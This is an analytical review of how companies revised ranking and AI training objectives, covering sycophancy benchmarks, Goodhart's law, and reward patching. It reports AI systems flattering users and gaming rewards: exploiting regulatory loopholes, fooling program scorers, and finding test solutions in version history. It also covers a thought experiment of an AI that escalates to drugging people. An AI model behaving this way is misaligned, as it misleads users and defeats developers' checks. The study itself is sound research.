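Tests of more recent models show that sycophancy is still common under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in simulated conversations with five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user and adapted to the tested model's replies as it repeated requests, appealed to its own experience and pushed back. A third model judged whether the tested model had given in to pressure or offered unearned praise, and separately whether it had ignored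 or dismissed the user's feelings.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of the 390 conversations designed to test this. That was close to the best result, 26.2% for Grok 4.6, and far below the worst, 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures overstate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios. They did not test GPT-4o, so the results can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved since 2025.

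Ninety-four percent of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them. A test on a fixed set of messages, like the offline one OpenAI used for GPT-5, might also miss most of them if the messages don't build up pressure in response to what the model writes.

Pulipaka and colleagues then added an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, along with those for a longer instruction that also asked for warmth in proportion to the situation.

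| Instruction | Sycophantic | Cold, dismissive or otherwise unsupportive |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Prioritise accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with proportionate warmth | 8.2% | No higher than baseline |

The accuracy instruction nearly eliminated sycophancy but made the model much less supportive. In the 110 conversations designed to test support, failures rose from one to 17. A company that measured only sycophancy would have counted this as a success. The longer instruction avoided most of the loss of support, but the researchers had tuned it against their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. The experiment shows how fixing sycophancy could make an assistant colder, although it changed the instructions and not the reward.

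Another comparison, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), examined ten models' responses to workplace and personal conflicts. GPT-5.4 was in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts, where the other person isn't there to give their side.

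OpenAI's later figures are harder to track over time. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for ChatGPT's August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy, although the company may still test for it internally. The report does cover emotional reliance on ChatGPT, using simulated users who adapt to the model. In these tests, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant.

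The model did significantly worse on offline self-harm tests, with compliance falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tested the model with real users, so it released the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be right, because the offline tests were deliberately difficult and a small increase in rare failures would be hard to detect in ordinary traffic.

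### Sycophancy from earlier stages of training

Fixing the reward may not be enough if a model is already sycophantic before reinforcement learning begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). The table shows how often the models gave socially sycophantic advice, for example by validating people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

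| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, made little difference. Across all three models and benchmarks, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. (The researchers had to give the untuned models a different kind of prompt and exclude incoherent answers, so the first column isn't perfectly comparable with the others.)

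This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. None of the three models had a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, and a new reward can still make a model worse than it was after fine-tuning. But the finding suggests that removing a bad reward would only return a model to its earlier level of sycophancy, as the rollback to GG seems to have done. Fine-tuning on responses from existing models could also pass on flattery, as it did with goblins.

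Rewards with no obvious connection to flattery may also increase it. OLMo 3's final stage of training rewarded answers that a program could verify. During that stage, its rate of agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Tülu 3's rate rose only 1.5 points during a similar stage, so this is not a general effect.

Rewards can also have good effects outside the setting where they apply. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model using a small number of conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including one for sycophancy, than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations. In a separate run, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about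 health, and the model also became less deceptive in other areas. As with the goblins, the behaviour spread beyond its original setting, but this time OpenAI had chosen the behaviour and tested for its effects elsewhere.

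## Why the revisions went wrong, compared across the cases

The table lists thirteen revisions at the four companies. For revisions that were repairs, the verdict concerns the harm the company meant to reduce.

| Case | Old objective | New objective | Intended repair | Observed result | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2012 | Views | Watch time | Stop rewarding clickbait | Views fell about 20% at launch, visits did not | Good for the launch, weak for later harms | Worked against clickbait |
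| YouTube, 2017 | Watch time | Watch time that viewers rate highly | Stop crediting regretted viewing | No published comparison | Weak | Unknown |
| YouTube, 2019 | Satisfaction and watch time | The same, with borderline videos demoted | Fewer harmful recommendations | Large fall, partly reversed by early 2020 | Fairly good, with an outside audit | Worked, then drifted |
| Facebook, 2018 | Relevance, including time spent | MSI | Less passive video, more conversation | Comments fell more slowly, divisive posts did well | Moderate | Probably moved the harm |
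| Facebook, 2020 | Angry reaction worth 1.5 likes | Angry reaction worth nothing | Less harmful content | Less misinformation, same activity | Fairly good, but no figures | Worked |
| Facebook, 2020 | MSI with downstream prediction | No downstream prediction for civic and health posts | Less false content | Less in early tests, but software missed many posts | Moderate | Worked in part |
| Facebook, 2021–22 | Comments and shares count for political posts | They do not count | Less anger and misinformation | Both fell in tests, and news outlets later lost most of their reactions | Good for the tests | Worked in tests, at a cost to publishers |
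| Facebook, 2021–22 (test only) | As above | Strong demotion of sensitive topics | Less political conflict | Trusted publishers lost more than distrusted ones | Fairly good | Moved the harm |
| X, 2025 | User-seconds | Unregretted user-seconds | Less negativity | No sign that X put it into use | None | No verdict |
| X, 2026 | Predicted replies | Predicted replies, times 15 for friends | Less ragebait | Large fall, according to X | Weak | Unknown |
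| OpenAI, April 2025 | Existing reward signals | Thumbs ratings added, with other changes | None | More flattery | Strong for the effect, weaker for the cause | New harm |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Existing reward signals | Reward for a nerdy style added | None | Goblins across ChatGPT | Fairly strong | New fault, mostly harmless |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Existing reward signals | Sycophancy score added | Less flattery | About 70% less, with complaints of coldness | Good for the fall, weak for the coldness | Worked, with a possible side effect |

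When anyone measured the result, the revision had nearly always changed the quantity it targeted, at least for a while. The damage appeared later or in something the company wasn't optimising. Most of the failures had more than one cause.

### The new measure was still a proxy

When YouTube replaced views with watch time, it exchanged one proxy for another. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become less reliable once it is optimized, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

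The simplest kind of failure is regressional. If a measure equals an item's true value plus random error, choosing the highest scores favors items with lucky errors as well as valuable ones. When value and error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a video that scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points better than average. Watch time has this fault, since someone may watch for an hour because a video is good or because it is hard to stop.

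No choice of proxy avoids the problem completely. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest kind to deal with, since one can discount high scores according to how noisy they are. YouTube did something similar when it began discounting minutes that viewers were unlikely to rate highly.

The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, value plus error, and finds that the law is very weak if the errors follow a bell curve. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, a higher score can go with a lower value among the highest-scoring items. The highest scores on Facebook were millions of times the average, and no post is plausibly that much more meaningful than another, so those scores were probably almost all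 error.

In extremal failure, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Facebook chose its 2018 weights partly from experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments than usual. Those experiments could show the effect of a few extra comments on an ordinary post, but they gave little evidence about a post with 16,000 comments, such as BuzzFeed's list about white people, where many of the commenters were arguing.

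Causal failure occurs when the intervention itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind.

Friendship on Facebook may have changed in a similar way. MSI gave extra credit to interactions between friends, on the assumption that friends matter to each other. But Cameron and colleagues describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued, without measuring the effect, that ranking had made friendship mean less. Because the feed rarely shows people posts that don't interest them, accepting a friend request has almost no downside. Friending someone then means, "I might conceivably care about something you share someday."

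The last type is adversarial failure, in which someone with different aims exploits the measure. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Facebook invited this kind of gaming when it gave 15 points to a comment containing only a full stop.

The same types apply to AI training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a model that predicts human ratings may learn to favour length, and training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. GPT-4o also became flattering without an adversary, because users' ratings reflected both how helpful an answer was and how much it agreed with them, and training increased both.

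Imperfect proxies can't fully explain why revisions went wrong, though, because every revision in the table still relied on one. Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions worked, even though its formula remained a crude measure of meaning.

### Producers adapted

Economists have studied a closely related problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. When the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for performance on a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. They mention the debate over paying teachers according to students' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered.

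In an invented example, a publisher divides ten hours per article between attracting comments, which the ranking rewards, and reporting, which the ranking can't measure. The publisher also values good reporting for its own sake. Suppose it maximises *w*√*c* + √*r*, where *c* and *r* are the hours spent on comments and reporting, and *w* is the strength of the reward. The publisher's best split is then *c*/*r* = *w*². Readers benefit only if an article is both engaging and well reported, so their benefit is √(*c* × *r*).

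| Reward for comments (*w*) | Hours on comments | Hours on reporting | Comments received | Benefit to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 224 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 283 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 300 | 3 |

Tripling the reward raises comments by a third and lowers the benefit to readers by 40%. A platform that counted only comments would record an improvement at each step.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strong the reward should be. If the measure is accurate, or the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for one measured and one unmeasured task reduces to this:

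best reward = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × amount of it displaced)

Suppose an extra hour on attracting comments is worth 3 and displaces 0.8 hours of reporting, which is worth 5 an hour. The best reward is 3 − 4 = −1. The employer should penalise the measured task even though it is useful, because it displaces something more useful. (If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the full formula makes the reward or penalty smaller.)

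In some cases the best reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home builder whose workmanship is essential but impossible to measure. The owner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to see. Facebook did something comparable in 2021, when it stopped giving political posts any points for predicted comments and shares. Their model also implies that it is better to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are not. A rough equivalent is ranking political posts and family photos by different rules.

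The parties and publishers that responded to Facebook's 2018 formula are the clearest example of adaptation. Hagey and Horwitz report that BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti listed "fad/junky science" and gross images, along with divisive posts, among the material that the new ranking favoured. According to Metz, Spanish parties said they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". The economic model has only one worker, but parties compete for space in the same feeds. They may have felt trapped because a party that ignores the reward loses attention to one that doesn't.

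Facebook's attempt to mute sensitive topics doesn't fit this explanation. During the tests, trusted publishers lost more views than distrusted ones. The change in ranking was enough to cause this loss without any adaptation, though adaptation could have made it worse later.

### Signals interacted

OpenAI typically tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. Testing ten adjustments separately takes ten tests, but testing every combination of them would take another 1,013. OpenAI says the combination of adjustments made the April 2025 update to GPT-4o so sycophantic. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, so the rewards may have interacted with a product feature as well as with each other.

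Facebook's demotions failed for a similar reason, since percentage cuts did little to the most viral posts when scores had no upper limit.

A company doesn't need to test every combination of changes if it tests the finished version properly. The interaction between changes helps explain how GPT-4o became so sycophantic, but the update passed its A/B test because that test measured what users liked.

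The goblins don't fit this explanation, because a single reward seems to have been enough to produce them.

### The target was too coarse

Facebook's plan to mute sensitive topics reduced political content in general, although users mainly objected to the hostility and misinformation in it. Zuckerberg had said Facebook was showing less politics because people were tired of it. In January 2025, he brought political content back, saying "We're getting feedback that people want to see this content again" (quoted in Daring Fireball, 2025).

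People's tastes may have changed, but both statements could also have been true all along. Someone can want news about an election without wanting to read a quarrel about it. If Facebook adjusts only the total amount of politics, this person will have a reason to complain at any setting.

Removing reshares was similarly crude, and left people in the 2020 experiment knowing less about the news. They also saw more uncivil content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*. One plausible reason is that posts from groups filled some of the space, and group members may argue more than friends do.

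A narrower target isn't always better. To demote only hostile political posts, Facebook would have to recognise hostility in every language it serves, and its software already had trouble recognising politics. YouTube chose a much narrower target in 2019, but recommendations of conspiracy videos fell and then partly rebounded.

### The tests missed slow and indirect effects

Small tests give publishers little reason to adapt. Suppose a test of MSI included 1% of a publisher's audience and doubled the reach of provocative posts among those people. The total reach of those posts would rise by only 1%, but after the launch it would double. Peretti complained in the autumn of 2018, months after the launch.

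A larger or longer test might not have shown the harm, because users in both groups would have seen the more provocative posts and argued with each other in the comments.

This explanation fits GPT-4o poorly because users noticed the flattery immediately. A longer test that still measured only approval and daily use might have made the update look even better.

Facebook's tests of muting politics worked as tests should, since they revealed the damage before a worldwide launch.

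### Repairs had to pass the old metric

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to The Information's summary of a New York Times report, the posts seen by the most people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad and demoted those posts.

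The model made objectionable posts less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal memo quoted by SFist (2020) described the results as good apart from this "decrease in sessions", and the team looked for a different approach because of it.

This case shows the conflict clearly because users had judged the posts. If the most widely seen posts are disproportionately bad, an effective repair has to remove some of what brings people back. A rule against losing sessions will then tend to block repairs because they are effective. Suppose three repairs reduce harmful views by 2%, 8% and 20%, and reduce sessions by 0%, 0.05% and 0.2%. A team that allows no loss of sessions can launch only the weakest one.

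When the metric falls, it can't show whether people find the site less useful or have just stopped checking it every hour to follow an argument. Zuckerberg's condition that a repair must not materially reduce MSI has the same problem.

Companies sometimes let the old metric fall. YouTube accepted a sharp drop in views in 2012, and Facebook later accepted slightly fewer log-ins when it stopped rewarding comments on political posts. These exceptions show that managers choose the guardrails and can change them.

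### Ignorance and unwillingness

In some of these cases, the company didn't understand the harm in time to prevent it. In others, it knew about the harm and had a plausible fix, but rejected or delayed it.

The goblins resulted from ignorance. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected a reward for nerdy playfulness to produce them, and the company had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The launch of MSI, with its hastily chosen weights, also went wrong largely through ignorance.

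The November 2018 memo on outrage warned Facebook that the financial incentives its algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission", Metz reports. It compared provocative posts to fast food, which has short-term value but does long-term harm. Despite this warning, Facebook kept rewarding predicted comments and shares on political posts until 2021, when it began testing the removal of those signals. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, then told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits, much the same argument the data scientists had made nearly three years earlier.

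YouTube took about as long to accept the idea of demoting borderline videos, which it had rejected by 2016.

Facebook's executives also had reasons other than business for resisting repairs. A 2020 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted on Election Law Blog, found that they had largely shelved research on polarisation and had weakened or blocked efforts to act on it. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, argued that trying to make conversations more civil was "paternalistic". His objection was serious, because a company that promotes civility has to decide which arguments are uncivil.

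The public mood also played a part. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), the activist Eli Pariser recalled sincere soul-searching at Facebook after the 2016 election. He said this began to change after the March 2018 scandal over the data firm Cambridge Analytica, and staff increasingly felt that the media would hate them whatever they did.

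Facebook also worried about appearing partisan. It denied withholding changes to the News Feed because of their likely effect on one political party, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report that internal documents contradict the denial. Fortune (2023) reports that conservative users were more likely to consume content that fact-checkers had labelled as misinformation. Demoting such content would therefore affect conservatives more, even if Facebook applied the same rule to everyone.

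The GPT-4o update falls between the two categories. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy and overrode its testers' doubts, but it was willing to act once the fault was obvious.

Hindsight makes companies look unwilling to fix problems more often than they were. Employees of a large company warn about many things, and journalists are most likely to quote the warnings that proved correct. A warning alone is therefore weak evidence that the company was unwilling to act. The evidence is much stronger when the company had already tested a repair and seen it work, as Facebook had with its downstream prediction. More testing could not have settled Facebook's decision, because the disagreement was about how much interaction the company should give up.

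### The case for the platforms

Many people like what engagement ranking gives them. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal experiment in which people without a ranked feed hid 50% more posts and engaged much less. Facebook still made more money, because these users scrolled past more advertisements while looking for something interesting. If Facebook had cared only about short-term revenue, it would have had a reason to abandon ranking. The employee who questioned ranking in 2018 also acknowledged that the evidence in its favour was "extensive, and nearly universal".

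This is good evidence that ranking helps people find posts they want. The experiment compared ranking with no ranking, so it doesn't show that the 2018 formula was better than the previous one. People can also enjoy posts that harm someone else. Twitter users, for example, said they wanted posts that insulted the other party.

Any change to a ranking also creates losers, because a post can rise only if another falls. The people who lose will often call the change harmful, so even a good revision will probably draw complaints from BuzzFeed or a political party. The muting of politics looked bad because publishers with a better reputation lost more readers than others, not simply because publishers lost readers.

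Critics may also expect too much from the ranking. Katie Harbath of the Bipartisan Policy Center said in Fortune that "people want a simple solution" to polarisation and that the 2020 election experiments showed it wasn't simple. Her point doesn't address the narrower criticism that MSI rewarded provocative posts.

The cases are hard to compare mainly because failures are more likely to become public than uneventful successes. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 ranking changes and 20 of them backfire. If outsiders learn about half of the failures but only 1% of the successes, they will know of about ten of each. About half of the changes they know of will have failed, although the true failure rate is 2%.

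Much of the evidence on Facebook was filtered in this way. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) explains that the more than 1,300 documents came from Frances Haugen, who had worked on the Civic Integrity team. Staff who look for harm naturally write about it, and a whistleblower has little reason to copy a report on a minor change that went well.

Other revisions leave too little evidence to judge. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that the company was ranking links partly by whether surveys suggested they were worth people's time, and Facebook soon extended this to photos and videos. The company gave no results, so the change could have been a considerable success or made no difference.

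The record can also understate failures. Companies choose which successes to announce, as YouTube did with its 70% reduction in borderline viewing, and a harm that builds up slowly may never be documented. The known cases can therefore show how revisions go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The sources may affect whether a failure looks like ignorance or unwillingness to act. Facebook's leaked memos contain arguments between staff who wanted repairs and managers who rejected them. OpenAI's own accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblins mostly describe honest mistakes. When reporters interviewed OpenAI employees about the update, the warnings before the launch sounded much clearer than in OpenAI's account.

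## What happens when a reward function is patched repeatedly

Facebook and YouTube sometimes left a known fault in place for years. An AI developer that patched its reward function as soon as each fault appeared would prevent some harm. But every patch also changes which behaviour scores highest, so repeated patching might never produce a reward function that captures what the developer wanted.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

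The best-known argument for pessimism comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would make them happier. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for this, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts to design a new one. When they penalise forcing drugs on people, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

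The patches fail because whatever made the banned strategy score highest usually makes close variants score high too. Suppose heroin scores 100 points, jokes score 20, and 500 other strategies the programmers would hate score in between. If each patch blocks one strategy, jokes score highest only after 501 patches. A broader patch could block many strategies, but the programmers would have to describe what those strategies have in common.

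The argument assumes that the AI searches for whatever scores highest, so blocking one strategy leads it to a similar one. It also assumes that there are too many possible strategies to list. This isn't true of noughts and crosses, where a programmer who wanted to keep an AI out of the centre could check every other square for an equivalent move. Finally, it assumes that the programmers can't define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't need to keep adding rules against unwanted kinds of win.

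The AI in the story also becomes more capable between patches. If its abilities stayed the same, the programmers might eventually run out of bad strategies to block.

In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that this way of building an AI "looks totally doomed", so he expected sensible developers to avoid it and build systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's preferred alternative, an AI that does what people would approve of, would still search for a maximum once someone worked out the details. They disagreed more about what developers would build than about patches. Companies such as OpenAI do train models to increase a weighted sum of reward signals, but the models start by imitating human writing, and developers often penalise them for moving too far from that starting point.

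Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came close to testing Yudkowsky's argument directly. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model proposed strategies for scoring well under the rules, without being told to look for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the system added a new rule to close it, and any later strategy that broke the new rule earned nothing.

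With reinforcement learning, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes in the real regulations. A copy that saw its own growing list of new rules but received no training found 43%. The patches redirected the search towards subtler loopholes that were harder to detect, rather than ending it.

This supports the pessimistic argument, but the experiment's design made an endless search more likely. The reward gave extra credit to strategies that beat the best score so far, and each patch targeted a loophole the model had just used. Another language model simulated the consequences, so some of the loopholes might not work in reality.

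Developers can constrain the AI as well as change its reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that developers can't prevent reward hacking unless they restrict the AI's possible strategies or control how it optimises. Arbital similarly recommends giving an AI a list of approved kinds of strategy rather than a growing list of forbidden ones.

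### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can fail even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a model in which a person values several attributes of the world that can't all increase at once because of a shared limit. The person gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

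Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and community well-being, but include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, the total value of all four rises at first and eventually falls below its starting level.

Suppose the designers of a feed value two attributes, conversation and civility, equally, so the total value is their sum. Suppose also that users' limited attention keeps conversation² + civility² from exceeding 100. The ranking objective counts only conversation.

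| Conversation | Civility | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 9.60 | 12.40 |
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.60 | 2.80 | 12.40 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

At the start, each extra unit of conversation reduces civility by only about 0.3 units, so increasing conversation makes the feed better. By the time conversation reaches 9.6, each extra unit reduces civility by about 3.4 units. The optimiser keeps increasing conversation because doing so still raises its objective.

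The main theorem applies to any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute, however the robot optimises it. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses. For any level of total value, however bad, fully optimising the proxy will bring the total down to that level or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, civility can't fall below zero, so the feed ends up only 2.4 points worse than it began.

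The theorem doesn't say how long this takes, so an incomplete proxy could be useful for years.

#### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person should reward the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use, which in the example is always the lower attribute. The designers would reward conversation at first and switch to civility once conversation passed 7.07, which would keep the total close to its maximum.

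This method is sure to improve the total only if several conditions hold:

- The designers know which attributes matter most at the moment, and how much they are worth.
- The optimiser lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to in order to raise a rewarded one. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of civility for a tiny gain in conversation, and the only safe choice would be to turn it off immediately.
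- The world changes slowly compared with how often the designers check. If conversation jumped from 2.8 to 9.6 between two checks, the whole benefit would have come and gone.
- The designers can still change the objective or stop the optimiser.

With more than two attributes, the improvement can still stop short of the best outcome. Reaching it is guaranteed only if the optimiser also leaves every omitted attribute unchanged in each round, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of them.

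Facebook's experience partly fits this model. If the company had been undervaluing interaction, as Mosseri said in 2018, rewarding interaction more was reasonable. But the formula contained no measure of civility, and Facebook was slow to stop rewarding comments on political posts after its data scientists warned about outrage. The model doesn't cover gaming, such as Facebook's full-stop comments, because it assumes the proxy measures conversation accurately.

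### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide to behavior in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an AI should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a complete definition of it.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind when she writes the reward, but the robot later comes across lava. Because the reward doesn't penalise lava, a robot that optimises it literally may drive straight through it.

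Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the situations they considered:

probability of choosing a written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot infers which goals could explain the written reward. On a map without lava, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could write the same reward, so the robot has to consider both possibilities.

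Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes ten steps. The direct route scores 16 points if lava is harmless, but −84 if the robot loses an extra 50 for each step on lava. The detour scores 10 either way, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible case takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulations where lava covered 5% of the map. It kept the robot out of lava much more reliably than following the reward literally, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no way to identify lava. The method worked less well when the designer based the reward on a classifier that labelled the ground as dirt, grass or target. This made it harder to infer which simple weighted sums could explain the reward, and how uncertain the robot should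 be about them.

The method could help with the nearest unblocked strategy. The AI would treat a penalty for giving people heroin as evidence that the programmers object to drugging people, so it would have a reason to avoid giving them cocaine too. But the 2017 experiments did not test a series of patches. The method works only if the AI considers a reward function close to the true one, and in these experiments every reward function it considered was a simple weighted sum.

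Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases instead. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that looks for situations worth showing to the designer before deployment. With a simulated designer, the tool led to better reward functions than choosing situations at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful situation was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward function led a self-driving car to crash.

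### How experts tune rewards

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer can at least write a reward that works in familiar situations. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts often can't do this, even for a very simple task.

In one experiment, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning each trained an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each person's reward function consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

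Of the final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% also did so when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% were faulty, so better training would only have made the agent better at maximising a faulty reward.

Most of the experts chose the numbers by ranking how good each state seemed. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best strategy under this seemingly sensible reward was to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step.

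Patches that reward progress towards a goal carry the same risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a useful step can lead to severe misalignment. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching its goal but then needs 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 points per step. If a patch gives it 5 points per step for waiting at a place along the way, it will score higher by staying there and never reaching the goal.

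Trial and error also made some rewards worse. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected an earlier reward that performed much better than their final one with at least one standard training algorithm. One expert replaced a reward that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031 under the same kind of algorithm.

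The experts had probably fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards while changing one training setting at a time. The rankings from best to worst under different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 would mean the same order). A developer who patches a reward until one model behaves well may therefore have to start again if the next model is trained differently.

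The sessions lasted only an hour, and the experts tried an average of about four rewards each. More attempts might have helped, but better feedback seems to matter more. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their reward scored pairs of video clips and which clip in each pair an expert preferred. Six also received a single score for how well their reward agreed with the expert overall.

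Agents trained on rewards from the six practitioners who had the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on rewards from the five who did not. The two groups made a similar number of adjustments, averaging 44 with the score and 50 without it. With only 11 people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

#### Automated revision

Language models can now do much of this work by writing a reward as computer code, training an agent with it, and revising the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that extra rounds bring diminishing returns. This is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing what the reward measures. Facebook's repairs to its 2018 formula were often weight adjustments too.

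Higher scores also didn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Nine of 67 agents trained to control a simulated humanoid earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The benchmark was part of the problem, since a simple script that made the humanoid hop backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

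Patching can work well when someone who understands the task checks the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people doing mathematical research with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to generate and improve programs. The system often exploited flaws in how users scored its programs, even after an automated critic had checked for them. Users still succeeded by watching a first attempt, correcting the objective and starting again. They had an advantage over most platforms because they could often recognise a fake solution and discard it without harming anyone.

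Developers can also remove the cause of some faults. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models training on programming tasks found existing solutions in the project's version history, leftover build files and duplicate folders. The developers deleted all these sources and protected the tests from tampering. A penalty for opening the version history would have left the solutions available in the other two places.

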